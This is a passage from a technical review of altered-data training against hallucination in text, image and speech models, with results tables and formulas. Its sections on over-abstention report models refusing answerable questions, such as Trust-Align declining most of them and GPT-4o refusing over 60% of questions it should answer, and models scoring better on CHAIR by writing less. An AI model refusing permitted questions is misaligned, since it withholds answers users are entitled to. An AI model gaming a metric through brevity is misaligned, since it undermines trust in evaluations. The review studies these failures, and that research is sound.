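Zhang and colleagues then varied the share of answerable examples. The figures below are averages for Llama-3.1-8B across the four parts of the benchmark, with the main reward. The last column is the share of questions that the model answers correctly with the evidence and declines to answer without it.

| Answerable share of training data | Answers without evidence | Abstains despite evidence | Right in both contexts |
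|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1% | 74.4% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 52.8% |
| 50% | 13.1% | 14.5% | 62.2% |
| 75% | 37.4% | 5.8% | 48.8% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The reward calculation helps explain the pattern. A model that can't tell the contexts apart can rely only on the proportions in its training data, so s is 0.25 when a quarter of the examples are answerable. This is below every threshold in the reward table, and the model does best by always abstaining. Llama could evidently tell the contexts apart to some extent, since it did much better with the main reward than it would have by always abstaining.

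With the symmetric reward and the same 25% share, training nearly failed. On ConFiQA's true passages, the model was right in both contexts for only 1.4% of questions, compared with 67.0% under the main reward. The two rewards did about equally well at a 50% share, and at 75% the symmetric reward did better, with 65.0% against 55.4%. The best share therefore depends on the reward, so developers need to tune them together.

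The best share of unanswerable examples probably also depends on the training method. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) reports on a question-answering model for banks, trained by supervised fine-tuning with the evidence missing from 10% to 30% of examples. A share of 22% gave the best trade-off between unsupported answers and needless refusals. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Llama did clearly worse with 25% unanswerable examples than with 50%. The models and tests also differ, so neither figure is a general rule.

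### Fewer hallucinations by answering less

Needless refusal, or over-abstention, is easy to miss because it doesn't add to the hallucination count. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, each once with the evidence and once without. With the evidence, it gives 80 correct answers and 10 wrong ones and abstains 10 times. Without the evidence, it answers 60 times and abstains 40 times. The 10 wrong answers and the 60 answers given without evidence make 70 hallucinations in 200 responses. Now suppose a program replaces a random half of the model's answers with "I don't know".

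| | Original model | Half its answers removed at random | Always abstains | Better at checking for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations in 200 responses | 70 (35%) | 35 (17.5%) | 0 | 20 (10%) |
| Share of its answers that are hallucinations | 47% | 47% | No answers | 20% |
| Abstains despite evidence | 10% | 55% | 100% | 10% |
| Answers with evidence, abstains without | 36% | 31.5% | 0% | 81% |
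| The same, and the answer is correct | 32% | 28% | 0% | 72% |

The random deletions halve the hallucination rate, but the model is no better at judging its source. The last two rows show PFaithBench's joint measures, decision faithfulness accuracy and strict faithfulness accuracy, calculated by treating the two responses to a question as independent. Both measures fall after the random deletions but rise sharply for the model that checks for evidence.

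The looser joint measure can still be misleading because it counts a wrong answer as a success if the evidence was present. Llama trained only on unanswerable examples scored 22.8% on it without giving one correct answer under sufficient context. On the strict measure, a model that answers perfectly when it has the evidence but never abstains scores zero. Abstaining at random half the time would raise its score to 25%, so a small rise from a low starting point is weak evidence that a model has learned when to abstain.

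Over-abstention rates also vary between tests. Llama-3.1-8B abstained despite the evidence 8.7% of the time on PFaithBench, but *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports 21.3% for the same model and 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. *LIT-RAGBench* suggests that weaker models abstain when a question requires reasoning they can't manage. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports over-refusal alongside precision, the share of refusals that were warranted, and recall, the share of warranted refusals that the model made. In one test without passages, a method that trains models to refuse questions they can't answer raised Qwen-2.5-7B's recall from 4% to 22%, but also raised its over-refusal rate from zero to 10.5%.

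### Refusal through preference pairs

In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train models to refuse unanswerable questions. Their method, Trust-Align, combined about 10,000 questions with different sets of documents. To make a question unanswerable, they chose documents that resembled the useful ones but didn't support the answer, and the preferred response was a refusal. For answerable questions, the preferred response was an answer with citations, which GPT-4 assembled from known facts.

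The rejected responses are real errors by a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which hallucinated or wrongly refused on about 41,000 of 70,000 inputs. Song and colleagues kept roughly the most severe half, about 19,000 pairs. The errors include wrongful refusals and answers to inputs the model should have refused, so the training discourages both.

When trained without unanswerable questions, Llama-3-8B answered every question in ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions. When they were included in training, it answered 56% of the ASQA questions; 64% of the full set were answerable. DPO gave better citations than supervised fine-tuning on most tests, but it was no more consistent at deciding when to refuse.

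To score refusals, they use

grounded refusal score = ½ (F1 for answering + F1 for refusing)

where each F1 combines precision and recall. This looks balanced, but the result depends on the mix of questions. In their ELI5 test set of long-form questions, 207 are answerable and 793 are not. A model that refuses everything scores 44.2, and one that answers everything scores 17.2. On ASQA the order reverses, at 26.3 and 39.2. Trust-Align's Llama-3-8B scored 63.6 and 65.5, well above either extreme.

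Their overall measure, Trust-Score, averages this with scores for correct answers and citations, so it can rise even when a model refuses far too many questions. On ExpertQA, which was not used for training, Trust-Align raised Llama-3.2-3B's Trust-Score from 41.0 to 49.0. But the model then answered only 7% of questions, down from 59%, and its score for correct answers fell from 33.5 to 11.7. About 31% of the questions were answerable, judging by the score of a model that answered them all, so the trained model must have refused at least three quarters of the questions it could have answered.

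An independent test showed the same problem. For *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote questions about the video game *Minecraft* and gave models only wiki pages from before a cut-off date. The 300 unanswerable questions concern features that the wiki documented later, such as copper horse armour. A model must say that it lacks the information, and saying that the item doesn't exist counts as an error. Trust-Align's 3-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained correctly on 89.3% of these questions, up from 35.7% for the base model, but attempted only 43.6% of the 700 answerable ones.

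A few of those refusals were reasonable, because the search system failed to return the relevant passage for 9% of the answerable questions, but that can't explain why the model declined more than half of them. Gemma 4 31B, without Trust-Align's training, abstained correctly 83.3% of the time and still attempted 95.7% of the answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the three abstention-trained models they tested had shifted the balance between abstaining correctly and attempting answerable questions without improving the trade-off.

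*GRACE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for judging whether the passages suffice and for identifying the supporting sentence before it answers. If the passages don't suffice, the model may give its best attempt with an explicit warning instead of refusing. The reward doesn't depend on the content of that attempt, so memorising answers doesn't increase it.

### Other reasons not to answer

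Deleting the evidence creates only one kind of unanswerable question. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used language models to damage answerable questions or their passages in six ways, using 176 specific edits.

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean an animal or sports equipment |
| Contradiction | The passage gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million |
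| Missing information | The passage omits the chief executive's name |
| False premise | The question concerns a "Mars division" that doesn't exist |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the passage has two people's salaries |
| Opinion instead of fact | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the passage gives their sizes |

Each defect comes in three strengths. The model should still answer at the mildest level and refuse at the other two, naming the defect. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with single passages, refusing for the right reason 73.0% of the time, but it did so only 36.1% of the time with several documents. GPT-4o missed just 4.3% of the necessary refusals on single passages, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Those questions contained mild defects, so they test over-abstention more harshly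 than PFaithBench's intact passages do. Across models, the rates of needless and missed refusals correlated at −0.78, which fits the trade-off that Thakur and colleagues found.

Missing information was the easiest defect to recognise, while nearly every model failed to recognise the wrong level of detail. Models also tended to cite missing information when the defect was something else. Training only on deleted evidence might strengthen that tendency, because it gives a model no practice with passages that contain a plausible answer at the wrong level of detail or two conflicting answers.

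## Altered data for image and speech models

Models that describe images or transcribe recordings can also invent things that aren't in the source. A model may mention a sink when describing a photograph of a kitchen without one, or write a sentence when transcribing a recording that contains no speech. Researchers have adapted most of the alterations used in text training for these models, and they can now edit an image so that a model's wrong answer becomes right.

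### Counting objects that aren't in the picture

Object hallucination means mentioning an object that is not in the image. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, found that the captioning models with the best scores for similarity to human captions did not always hallucinate less. They therefore introduced a separate measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which compares the objects in a caption with those known to be in the image. It has two versions:

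CHAIRi = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

Most studies use photographs from MSCOCO, a dataset with labels for 80 kinds of object, and a list of synonyms that maps "man" to "person". The table shows the count for four machine-written captions of one photograph of a man and a clock on a beach. The captions come from *Let there be a clock on the beach* (Biten, Gomez and Karatzas, 2021).

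| Caption | Objects counted | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| A man on a beach with a surfboard | Person, surfboard | Surfboard |
| A man standing on a beach holding a frisbee | Person, frisbee | Frisbee |
| A man standing on a beach near the ocean | Person | None |
| A man standing on a beach with a clock | Person, clock | None |

Two of the seven mentions are hallucinations, so CHAIRi is 29%. Two of the four captions contain a hallucination, so CHAIRs is 50%. "Beach" and "ocean" don't count because they aren't among the 80 labels. CHAIR doesn't penalize the third caption for leaving out the clock, so a model can improve its score by writing less. CHAIR also can't detect a wrong colour, number or action.

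### Making objects stop predicting each other

Surfboards and frisbees appear in many beach photographs, so a captioning model can guess them from the scene. Biten and colleagues tried to break this link by replacing object names in the training data. Captioning models of the time received visual features from an object detector. The researchers added the names of the objects as a second input, which let them alter part of the input without editing the image. For example, they could change "person" to "fork" in both the labels and a caption about a person playing with a dog. They also removed adjectives, because otherwise the model might learn phrases such as "cute little broccoli". At each step, the model trained on either the original or the altered version, chosen at random with equal probability.

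They compared three ways to choose the new object k, given another object i that stays in the caption. The first gives every object the same chance. The second favours rare combinations:

P(k | i) ∝ 1 / Mᵢₖ

Here Mᵢₖ is the number of times the two objects appear together. If people appear with surfboards 1,000 times and with clocks ten times, this rule picks a clock 100 times as often as a surfboard. The third uses the same rule but updates the counts after every swap, so that repeated swaps don't make a rare pair too common.

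The third method gave the lowest CHAIR scores for both captioning models tested, though some were ties. The table shows CHAIR scores after training with the ordinary loss.

| Model | Original | Labels added | Labels added, objects swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 10.1% | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| AoA | 9.1% | 7.1% | 6.2% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model the labels, and the swaps added less than a point. The swaps helped more when the researchers supplied perfect labels at test time, lowering AoA's rate from 4.4% to 2.7%. The swap-trained models also had a larger advantage over the originals on the 23.6% of test images with unusual pairs of objects.

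But the swaps did not teach the models to use the picture better. When the researchers hid the visual features from UpDown and left only the labels, swapping had lowered CHAIRs from 35.8% to 20.2%. When they hid the labels and left the picture, swapping had raised CHAIRs slightly, from 9.2% to 9.8%. This is to be expected, since the visual features of a swapped example still show, say, a person while the caption describes a fork. The captions also kept the same verbs when the objects changed, and Biten and colleagues concluded that actions would need their own augmentation.

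### Removing what the model expects to see

Researchers adapted these methods to vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a large language model. LRV-Instruction, a 2023 dataset, includes questions about absent objects or wrong attributes, with answers that correct the mistake. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) describes two later methods. HALVA replaces objects in a correct description with hallucinated ones and penalises only the altered phrases. POVID builds preference pairs by inserting plausible errors into the text and by distorting the image until the model makes its own mistakes.

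When training a model to describe videos, the model's own errors seem to be better negative examples than errors from GPT-4o. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) compared the two, using HALVA's strategy for the GPT-4o version, and found that using the model's own errors reduced both object and action hallucinations more.

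In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) combined the model's own errors with altered images. They explain why a model invents a familiar object by splitting its odds into two parts:

log [P(present) / P(absent)] = log (visual evidence) + log (prior odds)

Suppose that the word "kitchen" makes a sink nine times as likely to be present as absent, and the image favours absence by three to one. The combined odds are still three to one in favour of a sink, so the model reports one with a probability of 75%. To create training examples in which this prior is wrong, the researchers did the following:

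1. A detector found an object in a photograph, and a program masked it repeatedly until the detector no longer found it.
2. The model described the masked image ten times. The researchers kept the image if at least five descriptions mentioned the missing object.
3. The model wrote new descriptions, one sentence at a time. The researchers paired an accurate sentence with one that named an absent object, where both followed the same opening.
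4. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023. The last two rows use a separate set of about 800 masked images, chosen because several models had hallucinated on them.

| Measure | Untrained | Random objects masked | Objects the model tends to invent masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images: CHAIRs | 52.7% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
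| Masked images: describes the missing object | 68.6% | 37.2% | 18.8% |
| Masked images: answers "yes" when asked if it is there | 52.2% | 40.3% | 28.1% |

POVID reached a CHAIRs of 33.4% in the same comparison. Choosing objects that the model expects was clearly helpful on masked images, but random objects were enough for most of the gain on ordinary ones. When asked directly about a missing object, the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly confirmed it only 3.6% of the time, but it included the object in 47.0% of its descriptions. Training lowered the rate in descriptions to 17.4%.

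Yang and colleagues also tried contrasting images. They added pairs of original and masked images to another method's training set, so that the model learned to give a description a lower probability when it came with the masked image. CHAIRs fell from 5.5% to 1.5%, but scores on all four general benchmarks also fell, by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Most of the description is still true of the masked image, so the penalty also discourages correct statements. The researchers warn that this can make a model brief and reluctant to give detail, which would improve its CHAIR score.

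### Editing the image until the wrong answer is right

*DreamRealm* (Cui, Chai and colleagues, November 2026) produced the most developed dataset of this kind. When a model answers a question about an image incorrectly, *DreamRealm* edits the image to match the answer. In one example, the question asks for the size of a small red block and the model answers "large", so an image editor enlarges the block. The training data then contain the original image with the answer "small" and the edited image with the answer "large".

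The researchers collected wrong answers by sampling many responses and by listing other possible values, such as different colours or counts. They kept the answers the model gave the highest probability. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 edited the images, with instructions to change as little as possible, and another model and human reviewers checked the edits. This produced 43,483 edited images with answers, for 22 kinds of question.

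Let Tⱼᵢ be the average log-probability per token that the model gives answer j when it sees image i. For n images and their n matching answers, the loss includes two comparisons:

answer comparison = −(1/n) Σᵢ log [ exp(Tᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Tⱼᵢ) ]

image comparison = −(1/n) Σⱼ log [ exp(Tⱼⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(Tⱼᵢ) ]

The first loss compares all the answers for one image, and the second compares all the images for one answer. Training adds half of each to the ordinary loss on the correct pairs. Suppose "large" is a single token with a probability of 0.4 for the edited image and 0.3 for the original. The edited image's share of the total is 0.4/0.7, or 57%, and training pushes it towards 100%. A model that ignored the image would give "large" the same probability both times, so the share would stay at 50% and the second loss could not fall below ln 2, about 0.69, however well the model guessed the answer.

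Cui and colleagues trained three models, each on edits that matched its own errors. The models improved in 16 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The next table breaks down the result for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. HallusionBench contains difficult questions about images, including charts and visual illusions. MMVP gives credit here only if the model answers both items in a pair correctly.

| Training data | HallusionBench | MMVP | CHAIRs (lower is better) |
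|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 63.3% | 30.3% |
| Original images only | 62.2% | 62.7% | 11.0% |
| Original images and random edits | 70.8% | 69.3% | 8.0% |
| Original images and edits for the model's actual errors | 74.7% | 74.0% | 13.3% |
| The same, plus edits for other likely errors | 80.0% | 74.7% | 8.7% |

The CHAIR column would be misleading on its own. Ordinary fine-tuning on unedited images reduced CHAIRs by almost two thirds but made the model much worse on HallusionBench, and random edits gave the lowest CHAIRs. The other two columns are better evidence that edits should match the model's errors, although the full dataset presumably also contained more edited images. For InternVL3.5-8B, the full method increased CHAIRs from 12.0% to 15.3%, or from 36 to 46 of the 300 descriptions.

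Accuracy depended on the training loss as well as the data. On the same dataset, DPO lowered Qwen's HallusionBench accuracy to 69.1%, compared with 74.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 75.4% after group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

### From objects to attributes, relations and counts

A model that stops inventing objects may still get the colour or position of real ones wrong. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) reports separate scores for these errors. It introduces IC-VCO, which trains a model on contrasts between similar images, and compares it with other methods on LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The table shows results with one set of synthetic contrast images. AMBER and CRPE are benchmarks. mDPO extends DPO by adding a comparison between the original image and a corrupted or irrelevant one.

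| Training | Objects (AMBER) | Attributes (AMBER) | Relations (AMBER) | Relations (CRPE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 84.1 | 76.0 | 65.3 |
| DPO | 92.4 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 71.8 |
| mDPO | 95.7 | 87.1 | 74.8 | 71.2 |
| IC-VCO | 96.0 | 88.1 | 73.2 | 71.8 |

The two methods that contrast images improved most on objects but got worse on AMBER's questions about relations. AMBER uses yes-or-no questions, so the models may have become more likely to answer "no", which is right for an absent object but wrong for a relation that the image shows. On CRPE, however, all three methods improved on relations by about six points, so it is unclear whether learning about objects helps with relations.

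Yang and colleagues' method, which removed only objects, greatly improved results on CHAIR but barely changed them on HallusionBench (46.9% to 47.7%). DreamRealm improved HallusionBench results much more, but its data cover a wider range of questions. About 30% of its edited examples involve general counting and 9% involve charts. Its three models gained 4 to 22 points on HallusionBench's chart questions and 1 to 5 points on AMBER's questions about number. The images in these tests were new, but the training data included similar kinds of question. Cui and colleagues suggest that wider coverage would extend the benefit to other tasks, which implies that they don't expect much transfer without it.

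A narrower experiment shows how specific the learning can be. Li, Yoshie and Ieiri (2026), in *CFCamo*, trained a model to find camouflaged animals and other hidden objects. They paired each of 4,040 images with a copy from which an editing program had removed the target. The part of the reward that covers each pair was

reward = D₁ − D₂ + 2(A₂ − A₁) + D₁A₂

where D is 1 if the model marks an object, A is 1 if it abstains, and the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the original and edited images. Marking an object in both images earns zero, as does abstaining on both. The right pair of responses earns 4, and the reverse earns −3.

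On the largest test set, the share of pairs in which the model detected an object in the original and abstained on the copy rose from 64.6% to 87.7%. A model trained on the original images alone marked an object almost everywhere, and in a smaller version of the experiment it handled only 1.4% of pairs correctly. Adding the copies taught the model when to report camouflage but had no visible effect on other invented objects, as the score on POPE, a general test of object hallucination, changed by at most 0.19 points.

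### Speech recognition when nobody is speaking

The decoder of Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, works like a language model, so when the audio provides little evidence, it can fall back on common phrases such as "thank you for watching". *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a finding that about 1% of Whisper transcripts contain unsupported content, and that roughly 38% of those are potentially harmful or misleading. Unsupported content was more common in recordings with long pauses. Some speakers in the underlying study had aphasia, a language disorder that can cause such pauses.

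The usual measure of accuracy misses this problem. Word error rate is

WER = (substituted words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

Word error rate is undefined for audio without speech because it divides by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero. Researchers therefore count how often the model outputs any text for such audio. Published rates range from 40.3% for Whisper large-v3 in one study to 89.9% in another. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) shows that this variation is partly due to differences in what counts as text. Given 42 clips of room noise, large-v3 output words for 61.9% of them and at least a full stop for all of them.

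The simplest remedy for hallucination in speech recognition models is to add recordings without speech to the training set, with empty transcripts as targets. Speech datasets contain few such examples because their creators cut the recordings to the parts where people talk. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) applies this training to a few of the decoder's attention heads, which select the information the model uses. It identifies the three heads most responsible for hallucinations, then trains only those heads in each layer on noise with empty targets. Everything else stays frozen to protect ordinary recognition. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports that *Calm-Whisper* chose the heads by switching them off one at a time on UrbanSound8K, a collection of city sounds.

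Empty targets can also teach a model to ignore speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose training included non-speech audio. It wrote words for 9.3% of 1,168 voice-free sounds, compared with 80.7% for the base model. However, it recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, down from 68.0%, and its English word error rate rose from 3.5% to 10.6%. Some of this decline probably came from specialising in Malay, so Zolkepli also ran a controlled experiment.

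A speech generator read aloud phrases that Whisper tends to invent, and Zolkepli added 22,845 of these clips to the training data with the correct transcripts. The training data therefore included "thank you for watching" as the transcript when somebody says it, but not when music plays. Zolkepli trained 33 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had the same settings, but only one was trained on the spoken phrases. The table shows two of these pairs. The small and large modules are sets of about 29 million and 115 million extra weights added to Whisper large-v3.

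| Training | Writes words over voice-free audio | Recovers spoken phrases | English word error rate | Character error rate, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Small module, without spoken phrases | 97.9% | 58.5% | 3.6% | 53.7% |
| Small module, with spoken phrases | 61.1% | 81.0% | 3.5% | 38.5% |
| Large module, without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
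| Large module, with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |

Adding the phrases reduced false output in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved phrase recovery in 32. Zolkepli prefers the model in the last row, which also cut false output on room noise from 26 of the 42 clips to one. But its English error rate is just above the 4.0% limit that Zolkepli sets for a usable model. The small module meets that limit but still outputs words for 61% of the voice-free clips. Both perform worse than the original Whisper across the 58 languages, which testing only in English would not have shown.

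The first column measures performance on real recordings that were not in the training set, mostly with heavy background noise. The training clips came from the same collections, so the column does not test performance on new kinds of noise. Zolkepli gathered the test recordings by looking for audio on which a model failed, which helps explain the starting rate of 99.9%.

Adding the phrases reduced the share of empty targets from 77% to 47%, so any large set of ordinary speech might have had some of the same effect. Zolkepli attributes the phrases' benefit to the change in balance, but a run with the same amount of other speech would be needed to show whether the particular phrases matter.

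Not all newer models invent speech when given silent audio. *MECAT* (2025), a benchmark for audio understanding, prints several models' descriptions of two silent clips. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B reported someone saying "I'm going to go ahead and do that", while Gemini-2.5-Pro and a newer Qwen model correctly reported no speech in either clip. Two clips are too few to estimate how often models make this error.

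### Harmless changes and editing traces

Changing a word in a text often changes what it claims, but an image can become slightly darker, or a recording slightly noisier, and still match its description or transcript. This makes it easier to train image and speech models for stability without making the target false. *Hallucination at a Glance* (2025) uses a dataset of over 50,000 examples with small edits to details such as attributes, counts and positions, each with a matching caption. It also adds a loss term that keeps the model's internal representation of an image from changing too much after a small edit.

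Zolkepli tested adding two seconds of room noise before and after a spoken phrase, which doesn't alter the words. Whisper large-v3's recovery rate fell only from 69.8% to 68.5%, but the Malay model's fell from 41.1% to 35.4%, so training with non-speech audio had not made it robust to noise around speech. Stronger changes can remove the evidence for an output. If distortion completely hides an object, a caption that mentions it is no longer faithful to the image.

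Image-editing software leaves traces that people can't easily see. Many editors compress and rebuild the whole image, even when they change only a small area. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) shows that this removes fine detail throughout the image, and that most leading detectors of edited images rely mainly on this loss instead of the new content. The researchers demonstrated this by restoring the original pixels outside the edited area. A model trained on edited images could use the same shortcut and learn to associate the traces with a missing object.

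CFCamo is open to this objection because the same editing program removed the objects from its training and test images. DreamRealm mixes original and edited images, so a trace of editing could help the model reject the original answer. But Qwen's training data have about two edited images for each original, and the model can't tell the edited images apart just by detecting that they were edited. Editing traces also don't easily explain Qwen's improvement on benchmarks with ordinary images or Yang and colleagues' improvement on CHAIR, although one description from their trained model mentions a "black background" that may be the mask itself.

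Synthetic speech raises a similar concern, and Zolkepli acknowledges that the model may have learned something about the voice generator. In Zolkepli's data, clips with empty targets are mostly real recordings, while many clips with words use generated voices. The test of phrase recovery also uses generated voices.

Researchers can check for traces left by an image editor by sending an image through it with an instruction to change nothing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) did this with 500 images and found that Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer in 3.6% of cases. The average shift in its answer probabilities was 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.096 when the editor removed an object. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) suggests a way to remove the difference in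 traces between ordinary and counterfactual training images. It used an image model to recreate both kinds, so both carried that model's traces.

Their results show a second bias in edited data. They accepted 89% of the generated images for questions about colour but only 36% for counting and 38% for spatial relations. A dataset that keeps every successful edit will therefore contain many colour changes and few changes to counts or spatial relations, which are harder to produce.

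## Whether training on some alterations protects against others

A shortage of edits to counts would matter less if training on edits to colours also reduced a model's mistakes about numbers. Every method described so far depends on some transfer of this kind, because researchers can't anticipate all the mistakes a model will make.

### How far the test is from the training data

Almost any method looks good if the test repeats the training alteration on new examples. In rough order of difficulty, researchers can test a trained model on:

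1. new sentences with the same alteration, such as a familiar stray token in an unfamiliar sentence
2. the same alteration with new tokens, names or positions
3. a type of alteration missing from the training data, such as a deleted phrase after training on swapped names
4. ordinary inputs, where any hallucinations are natural
5. other domains, languages or tasks

The order isn't strict. A test that adds familiar stray tokens to legal documents changes the domain but not the type of alteration. A model could pass it and still hallucinate on ordinary sentences from its own domain. The table places each earlier study according to its most distant test.

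| Most distant test | Study | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences | Zhang, Cao and colleagues | Replaced facts | GPT-2 gave the substitute answer for 90.8% of training examples and about 64% of new ones |
| New tokens or positions | Agarwal and colleagues | Inserted tokens | Most protection against the token types and positions used in training |
| New type of alteration | Chen and colleagues | Replaced facts, for a conflict detector | 98.6% on new swaps, 13.6% on conflicts from ambiguous questions |
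| New type of alteration | Bi and colleagues | Replaced facts, in preference pairs | Higher accuracy when an instruction, not a passage, changed the facts |
| Natural errors | Cao, Dong and colleagues | Corrupted summaries | Repaired 62% of artificial errors and 18% of real ones |
| Natural hallucinations | Yang and colleagues | Masked objects | Descriptions with an invented object fell from 52.7% to 4.0% for one model |
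| New domains | Sánchez-Cartagena and colleagues | Disturbed targets | Higher BLEU on software, legal and medical texts |
| New domains | Longpre and colleagues | Replaced facts | 4.4 points more accurate on ordinary news passages |
| New datasets | Köksal and colleagues | Passages written around false answers | Average F1 up by 3.3 points |
| New tasks | Si and colleagues | True and false passages, with rewards | Fully supported BBC summaries rose from 64.2% to 74.4% |
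| New languages | Tang and colleagues | The model's own hallucinations | Natural hallucinations fell by 89% |

The results for new domains are encouraging, but most studies measured accuracy or word overlap, which can improve even when hallucinations don't decrease. Few of these studies left one type of alteration out of training to test whether training on the others protected against it. The clearest experiments of that kind tested detectors.

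### Detectors that train on one kind of error

Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, trained a detector to check paraphrases. It classifies each grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its object, as supported or unsupported by the original sentence.

They made four kinds of data without human labels. The first swaps words of the same grammatical class within a sentence. The second uses the weakest of ten model-written paraphrases and labels a link as an error if it appears in neither the original nor a good paraphrase. The third consists of valid paraphrases with small changes such as synonyms, so every link is supported. The fourth imitates invented content, mainly by deleting a phrase from the source but keeping it in the output, and every labelled link is unsupported. The table gives the detector's accuracy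 on each kind.

| Training data | Word swaps | Paraphraser's output | Synonyms | Invented content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word swaps | 98.5% | 71.6% | 29.6% | 80.0% |
| Paraphraser's output | 90.2% | 88.4% | 82.9% | 74.8% |
| The same, plus synonyms | 90.5% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 73.9% |
| The same, plus synonyms and invented content | 92.4% | 87.8% | 96.9% | 97.6% |

The detector trained on word swaps scored 71.6% on the paraphraser's output, less than the 72.7% it would have scored by calling every link supported. On synonyms, it rejected about 70% of the links, although all were correct. The training data explain this fairly well, because they contain no changes of wording that preserve the meaning. In a sentence with swapped words, every unchanged link is correct and every new link is an error, so a detector can get a perfect score by checking whether the link appears in the source.

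The other rows suggest that each kind of error needed its own examples. Adding synonyms to the training data improved accuracy on synonyms, but accuracy on invented content improved only when the data included examples of it. The additions did almost no harm elsewhere.

Goyal and Durrett (2021) tested detectors on real summaries in a second paper, *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*. They made one training set with the rules that Kryściński and colleagues use to corrupt summaries, and another from a paraphrase model's tenth-best version of each summary. A third set contained 2,000 BBC summaries with human labels. The figures below weight supported and unsupported summaries equally, so guessing scores 50%. The ranges cover several detector designs.

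| Training data | Real CNN and Daily Mail summaries | Real BBC summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption by rules | 72.3–76.7% | 50.9–53.6% |
| Tenth-best paraphrases | 64.4–72.1% | 51.6–54.2% |
| Human-labelled BBC summaries | At most 55.9% | 65.6–78.7% |

The first two kinds of detector scored over 90% on new artificial errors in CNN and Daily Mail summaries, but were close to guessing on real BBC summaries, although they had trained on at least 40,000 examples. About 60% of the errors BART made on BBC articles were extrinsic, while the rules mostly rearrange or negate what the article already contains. The paraphrase model's errors were meant to be more realistic, but for CNN and Daily Mail summaries they made worse training data than the rule-based errors.

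The use of artificial errors can't be the whole explanation, because the detector trained on real BBC errors also failed on CNN and Daily Mail summaries. Summarisers make different mistakes on CNN and Daily Mail articles, where they rarely invent new content and more often confuse events when they shorten or merge sentences. A training set of real errors can therefore still be a poor match for the errors in another domain.

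In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues at Amazon (2024) report wider transfer. They had six language models write faulty replies for three collections of conversations. The replies made no sense, were irrelevant, or named the wrong entity, such as a different film. The researchers then removed one of these three patterns at a time from the training data.

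Leaving either nonsensical or irrelevant replies out of training lowered the detectors' F1 on the missing pattern by at most 0.024. Training on one of these patterns probably helps detect the other, since both produce a reply that doesn't fit the conversation. Wrong entities were harder to detect without training examples, as the next table shows. The last column gives the score of language models that were prompted but not trained as detectors.

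| Conversations | All patterns in training | Wrong entities left out | Left out, with errors from several models | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDialKG | 0.858 | 0.451 | 0.762 | 0.670 |
| ReDial | 0.849 | 0.719 | 0.773 | 0.615 |
| SalesBot | 0.932 | 0.751 | 0.822 | 0.616 |

Collecting the other errors from several language models recovered much of the loss without enlarging the training set. This mixture also helped detectors recognise errors by models that had not supplied training data, raising the average F1 from 0.846 to 0.878. But it didn't help on new collections of conversations, where F1 was 0.867 without the mixture and 0.858 with it. The variety seems to have helped mainly with the kind of difference it covered, which was the model producing the errors. All the test errors were artificial and followed the same three descriptions, so these scores don't measure how well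 the detectors find natural hallucinations.

Results from detectors are only indirect evidence about generators. A detector judges a finished sentence, while a generator chooses each next word and can make errors because it hardly uses the source. Training on altered data might make a generator rely more on its source, which could prevent many kinds of error, including some that a detector with the same training would miss. But a model that can detect a false date in an existing summary may still write one in its own.

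Detectors can affect generators directly when researchers use them to select or clean training data. In their 2021 paper, Goyal and Durrett used the detector with human-labelled training data to mark unsupported words in BBC reference summaries. They then left those words out of the summariser's loss:

loss = −Σⱼ Mⱼ log p(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁, x)

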